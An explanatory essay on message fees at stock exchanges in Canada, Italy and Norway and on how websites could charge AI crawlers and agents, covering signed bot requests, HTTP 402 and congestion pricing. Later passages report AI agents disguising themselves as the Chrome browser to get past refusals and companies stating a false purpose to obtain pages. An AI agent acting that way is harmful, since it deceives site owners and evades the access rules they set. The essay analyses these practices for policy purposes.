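On an electronic exchange, a trader can post a limit order, which is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, and can change or cancel it until somebody accepts it. A market order trades at once at the best price available. Many fast trading firms are market makers, which post prices for both buying and selling and earn the difference, called the bid-ask spread. They change their prices whenever news arrives or the price of a related share changes, so they may send the exchange hundreds of messages for each trade.

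The order-to-trade ratio measures this. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017), an exchange calculates the ratio for each member and each share at least once per trading session:

(number of orders ÷ number of transactions) − 1

The exchange also makes the same calculation using the number of shares instead of orders, and a member must stay within both limits. New orders, changes and cancellations all count as orders. Changing a limit order counts as two, because it amounts to cancelling one order and entering another. Changing a market maker's two-sided quote counts as four. Cancellations after a lost connection don't count.

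Suppose the limit is 100. A market maker posts one quote in the morning, changes it 6,000 times (about once every five seconds), withdraws it at the close and completes 200 trades. Posting the quote counts as 2 orders, the changes as 24,000 and the withdrawal as 2, which makes 24,004 orders and a ratio of about 119. To stay within the limit, the firm would have to make at least 38 more trades or change its quote no more than 5,049 times.

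Exchanges can enforce such a limit because nobody trades on them anonymously. *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) explains that traders in Canada reach the exchange through a licensed broker and that every message carries an identifier. The exchange can therefore count each sender's messages and knows which broker to bill. The paper classed 94 of 3,516 identifiers as heavy senders, and those 94 produced about 82% of all messages. A website usually has only a visitor's internet address and a name that the visitor chose.

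### Canada's fee per message

IIROC, the non-profit body that supervised trading in Canada, recovers its costs from brokers and exchanges. Its charges depended only on trading until April 2012, when it also began charging for every message, whether or not a trade followed. Malinova and colleagues cite a bank's estimate that the charge was about 0.022 cents a message in the first month. At that rate, the average heavy sender's 250,000 messages a day would have cost about $55 a day.

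Messages in the shares studied fell by about 30% from March to April, a large response to such a low fee. Traders did not know the fee beforehand because it depended on how many messages everyone else sent, so a firm that stayed active while others withdrew might have faced a much larger bill. The charge per trade also rose, from roughly 2.2 cents to 5.5 cents, so the message fee may not explain the whole fall.

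Bid-ask spreads widened by 9%. Suppose a market maker offers to sell a share at $10.02 and news then makes the share worth $10.05. If the market maker is slow to raise its price, a faster trader buys at $10.02 and the market maker loses three cents. When every update costs money, market makers update less often, lose money this way more often and widen the spread to compensate. The fee covered the burden that messages put on the computers processing them, but took no account of their benefit in keeping prices current for everyone else.

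It is less clear who paid. In the 2013 version of their study, Malinova and colleagues found that institutions paid wider spreads while retail traders did not pay significantly more, although retail traders' limit orders did worse. According to *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2019), the version published in 2018 found that retail traders also paid wider spreads, by 0.9 basis points, or nine cents on a $1,000 trade.

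Korajczyk and Murphy examined about 1.2 million institutional trades and found that, after the fee began, trades above about $2 million became cheaper and smaller ones more expensive. An institution that wants $5 million of shares usually buys them in pieces. Fast traders can detect the pattern and raise their prices or buy alongside the institution, which pushes the price up before it has finished. This effect on the price shrank by about 15%, which outweighed a rise of about three basis points in the fixed part of the cost only for the larger trades.

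Institutions whose earlier trades had been the most profitable saved the most. Korajczyk and Murphy conclude in *Do High-Frequency Traders Improve your Implementation Shortfall?* (2020) that the fee increased the subsidy that well-informed traders receive from everyone else. The regulator probably did not intend this effect, since it was trying to recover the cost of its computers.

### Italy and Norway

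The Milan exchange introduced its own charge a day after Canada's, at the request of the Italian regulator. Each day, a firm paid one euro cent for each order above 100 per trade, rising to 2.5 cents above 1,000 per trade, up to a maximum of €1,000. A firm with 500 trades and 200,000 orders was 150,000 orders above the threshold and owed €1,500. The cap reduced this to €1,000, so any further orders that day added nothing to the charge.

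Despite the cap, the average ratio fell from between 30 and 200 to 10 or less, and the charge raised almost no money. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, take these figures from a study by the regulator. They suspect that the few firms affected feared stricter rules more than the charge.

Friederich and Payne compared 51 Italian shares with 51 similar ones in other euro countries, for two months before and after the change. Italian spreads did not widen by comparison, but the amount on offer at the best price fell by about 20%, and the amount at the five best prices by about 30%. Trades also moved prices about 45% further than before. Traders could have avoided the charge by using rival exchanges, but the amount on offer across all exchanges fell too.

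In *Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?*, Capelle-Blancard (2015) followed about 100 Italian and 120 German companies for three years and found no lasting effect. Trading fell over four months, but the drop disappeared over the longer period. These results agree with Friederich and Payne's about spreads but not about how far trades moved prices. Capelle-Blancard did not measure the amount on offer, where Friederich and Payne found much of the damage. The harm in the first months seems well supported, but it is doubtful that it lasted.

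The Oslo exchange designed its charge to avoid this harm. From September 2012, it billed 0.05 kroner for each message above 70 per trade, counted over a month. It exempted orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second, as well as changes that improved a price or increased the amount on offer. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2017), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found that trading conditions did not worsen, which they attribute to the exemptions.

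The exemptions are sensible, but the charge may also have done little harm because it barely changed firms' behaviour. The average ratio had already fallen from 24.4 in the autumn of 2011 to 17.3 in the first months of 2012, before the charge began, and was 16.7 afterwards. The firms with the most extreme ratios did reduce them, though some would probably have done so anyway after an unusual month.

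A company that runs an AI search tool is in a similar position to a market maker. If it pays for every fetch, it has a reason to keep old copies for longer, which reduces the host's load but gives users more outdated answers. A website could follow the Oslo exchange and exempt requests that help others, such as those from a search crawler that sends it readers.

### How a website could send a bill

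A website first has to establish whom to charge. Web Bot Auth is a method for companies to sign their bots' requests:

1. The company creates a pair of matching keys. It publishes one at its own web address and keeps the other secret.
2. Its bot uses the secret key to sign each request, which includes the company's address and an expiry time.
3. The host looks up the published key and checks that it matches the signature.

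Another program can copy the company's name but cannot produce its signature. According to Chowdhury, a working group of the IETF, which develops internet standards, adopted the method as a draft standard in September 2026. A signature identifies the company but doesn't determine what its bot may do or how much the company should pay.

Websites can request payment with HTTP 402, a response code that means "Payment Required". Cloudflare has been testing a service called Pay Per Crawl with selected customers since July 2025. A site owner chooses whether to allow, block or charge each AI crawler that Cloudflare can identify. If the owner chooses to charge, the crawler receives a 402 response instead of the page, and Cloudflare handles the payment if the crawler's operator agrees to pay. The service works only for sites that route their traffic through Cloudflare.

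Chowdhury's terms.txt would let a site charge from its own server. The site publishes a file with its terms for each section and each purpose. In Chowdhury's example, search engines and archives read articles free, AI training costs $0.002 a request, and an agent pays $0.01 for a premium page. A paid request works like this:

1. The agent reads the file and obtains a payment voucher. For subscribers' pages it also needs a token showing that a subscriber sent it, which contains a pseudonym in place of the subscriber's name.
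2. It sends a signed request that states its purpose, with the voucher and token attached.
3. The server checks the signature, makes sure that the request is not a copy of an earlier one, and then checks the token, the terms and the payment.
4. If all is well, the server sends the page with a signed receipt and adds the receipt to a log. If the payment is missing, it sends a 402 response with the price.

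The log resembles an exchange's record of messages, since both sides can use it to prove what the server delivered and on what terms. But the checks add load. In Chowdhury's test on a single processor, a paid request took 0.65 milliseconds longer than an ordinary one, and a 402 response took 0.37 milliseconds longer. A request to the booking site needs 1 millisecond of work on average, so if every visitor paid and the same machine did the checking, capacity would fall from 1,000 requests a second to about 600. Faster software or a second machine would reduce the problem.

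### How often sites ask for payment

Chowdhury has built a working prototype of terms.txt, but there seem to be no public figures on how many sites use it. There is better evidence on 402 responses. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from 4,705 popular sites in October 2026. Between requests they changed only the name their program gave, using those of various AI bots and the Chrome browser.

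About 21% of the sites refused the program when it identified itself as ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's user-triggered fetcher, but served it when it identified itself as Chrome. Across all the AI names, 82% of refusals were plain ones (HTTP 403), 7% were timeouts, and 3.9% were requests for payment (HTTP 402). If the same 3.9% rate applied to ChatGPT-User, fewer than 1% of the sites requested payment from it. Some of the companies behind the bots may never pay when a site requests it.

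### A charge equal to the delay

Jørgensen and colleagues compare excessive messages to cars on a crowded road. A congestion charge is meant mainly to persuade some drivers to travel at another time, rather than to raise revenue. Italy's charge raised almost nothing, which by that standard means it partly worked.

The ideal congestion charge equals the cost that one more request imposes on everyone else. If an hour of waiting is worth $10, the delays already calculated for the booking site give these charges:

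| Load (requests a second) | Delay imposed on others | Charge per request | Cost of checking every minute for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 ms | $0.0000056 | Less than 1 cent |
| 900 | 90 ms | $0.00025 | 36 cents |
| 990 | 9.9 s | $0.0275 | $39.60 |

A flat price of $0.002, like the one for AI training in Chowdhury's example, comes to $2.88 a day whatever the load. That is 360 times too high when the site is half busy and covers less than a tenth of the cost of the delay when the site is nearly full. A flat price gives nobody a reason to move a check from a busy hour to a quiet one. It is also the same for a cached page as for a long database search. The Canadian, Italian and Norwegian charges also did not depend on how busy the exchange was.

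However, the site can't simply charge the price in the last row. Few people would pay $39.60 a day to watch for a campsite, so most would tell their agents to check less often. If the load then fell to 900, the correct price would be 36 cents a day, and keeping the old price would discourage checks that hardly delay anyone. The site would have to adjust the price until it was correct for the resulting load.

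Agents would also need to know the current price. The site could include it in every 402 response, but thousands of agents checking whether the price had dropped would bring back the load the charge was meant to remove. Publishing the price in a small cached file would avoid most of this. The host's incentives would be harder to fix. A host that keeps the money earns the most per request when its site is slowest, so it has less reason to add capacity.

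### Who would escape the charge, and who could not

Signing is voluntary, so a charge falls first on companies that identify their bots honestly. Chen and colleagues found that 61% of the refusals their program met under AI names disappeared when it claimed to be Chrome. Charging gives companies another reason to disguise their bots. Chowdhury proposes reserving paid pages and subscribers' content for agents that sign. That could work for a newspaper's archive, but it would do little for the booking site's availability page, which people must be able to open without signing. A company can also sign honestly but lie about its purpose, for example by saying it wants a page for search and then training a model on it. The host may find out and withdraw its permission, but only after delivering the page.

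A host could stop disguised agents by requiring a signature from every visitor, but people could then no longer read a page without identifying themselves. The web would become more like an exchange, where anonymous trading was never possible. terms.txt lets sites keep public pages open to unsigned visitors, and the pseudonym in the token hides a subscriber's identity from the site, though not from the service that issued the token. This is a reasonable compromise, but disguised agents can read the public pages too, so hosts that allow anonymous reading will probably have to accept some unpaid traffic.

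Charges also weigh more heavily on people with little money. At $0.002 a page, a million pages cost $2,000, which is trivial for a large AI company but a serious expense for a doctoral student. Because terms.txt has a separate category for research, a site could make research access free, but somebody would then have to decide who counts as a researcher.

Small operators are already at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues took 180 pages that had refused their program when it used the name of Anthropic's fetcher, and asked the real fetcher, which works from published internet addresses, to open them. It received 77% of the pages. Signatures could help researchers and small developers, because anyone can publish a key without owning a block of addresses. But a host that accepts only signatures from companies it recognises would still shut them out.

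In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) reject charging for every query. They argue that an agent acting for a person should have the same access and obligations as that person, and that sites should use rate limits instead of blocking all agents. This would protect people who use agents lightly, but it doesn't solve the booking site's problem, since 59,400 agents can each stay within a generous limit. A free allowance with a charge above it, as in Milan, seems fairer than charging for every query or for none. It would need a reliable way to identify users, because a company could otherwise pose as a thousand users and collect a thousand allowances.

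Payment would probably give more power to intermediaries such as Cloudflare. Sites using Cloudflare or its competitor Akamai made up 49% of those that Chen and colleagues tested but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Most sites that refused user-triggered fetchers had no rule against them in robots.txt, so an AI company could not have learned of the refusal from the site's stated policy. According to Chowdhury, Cloudflare also announced that for sites joining from 15 September 2026, it would block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertising unless the owner chose otherwise.

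IIROC only recovered its costs, whereas Cloudflare is a business that would set the defaults and handle the money. An open standard would limit Cloudflare's power by letting sites charge without it. Small sites may still prefer an intermediary. The Community Science Institute, for example, is unlikely to want to run its own payment system for water-quality data.

The last difficulty is deciding what to count. AI search tools often answer many questions from one stored copy of a page. If a company fetches a page six times in a day and uses it in 1,440 answers, the publisher earns 1.2 cents at $0.002 per fetch. In July 2026, Cloudflare said it was starting to turn Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use, which pays publishers when their content appears in an answer. It said it was trying this with the search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com.

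That may be a better price for the content, but it reflects the load on the host's server less accurately. The server handled six requests, and a company that fetched the page again for every answer would pay the same while sending 240 times as many. A host that wants to be paid for its writing and also to discourage traffic at busy times needs two separate prices, one per answer and one per fetch.
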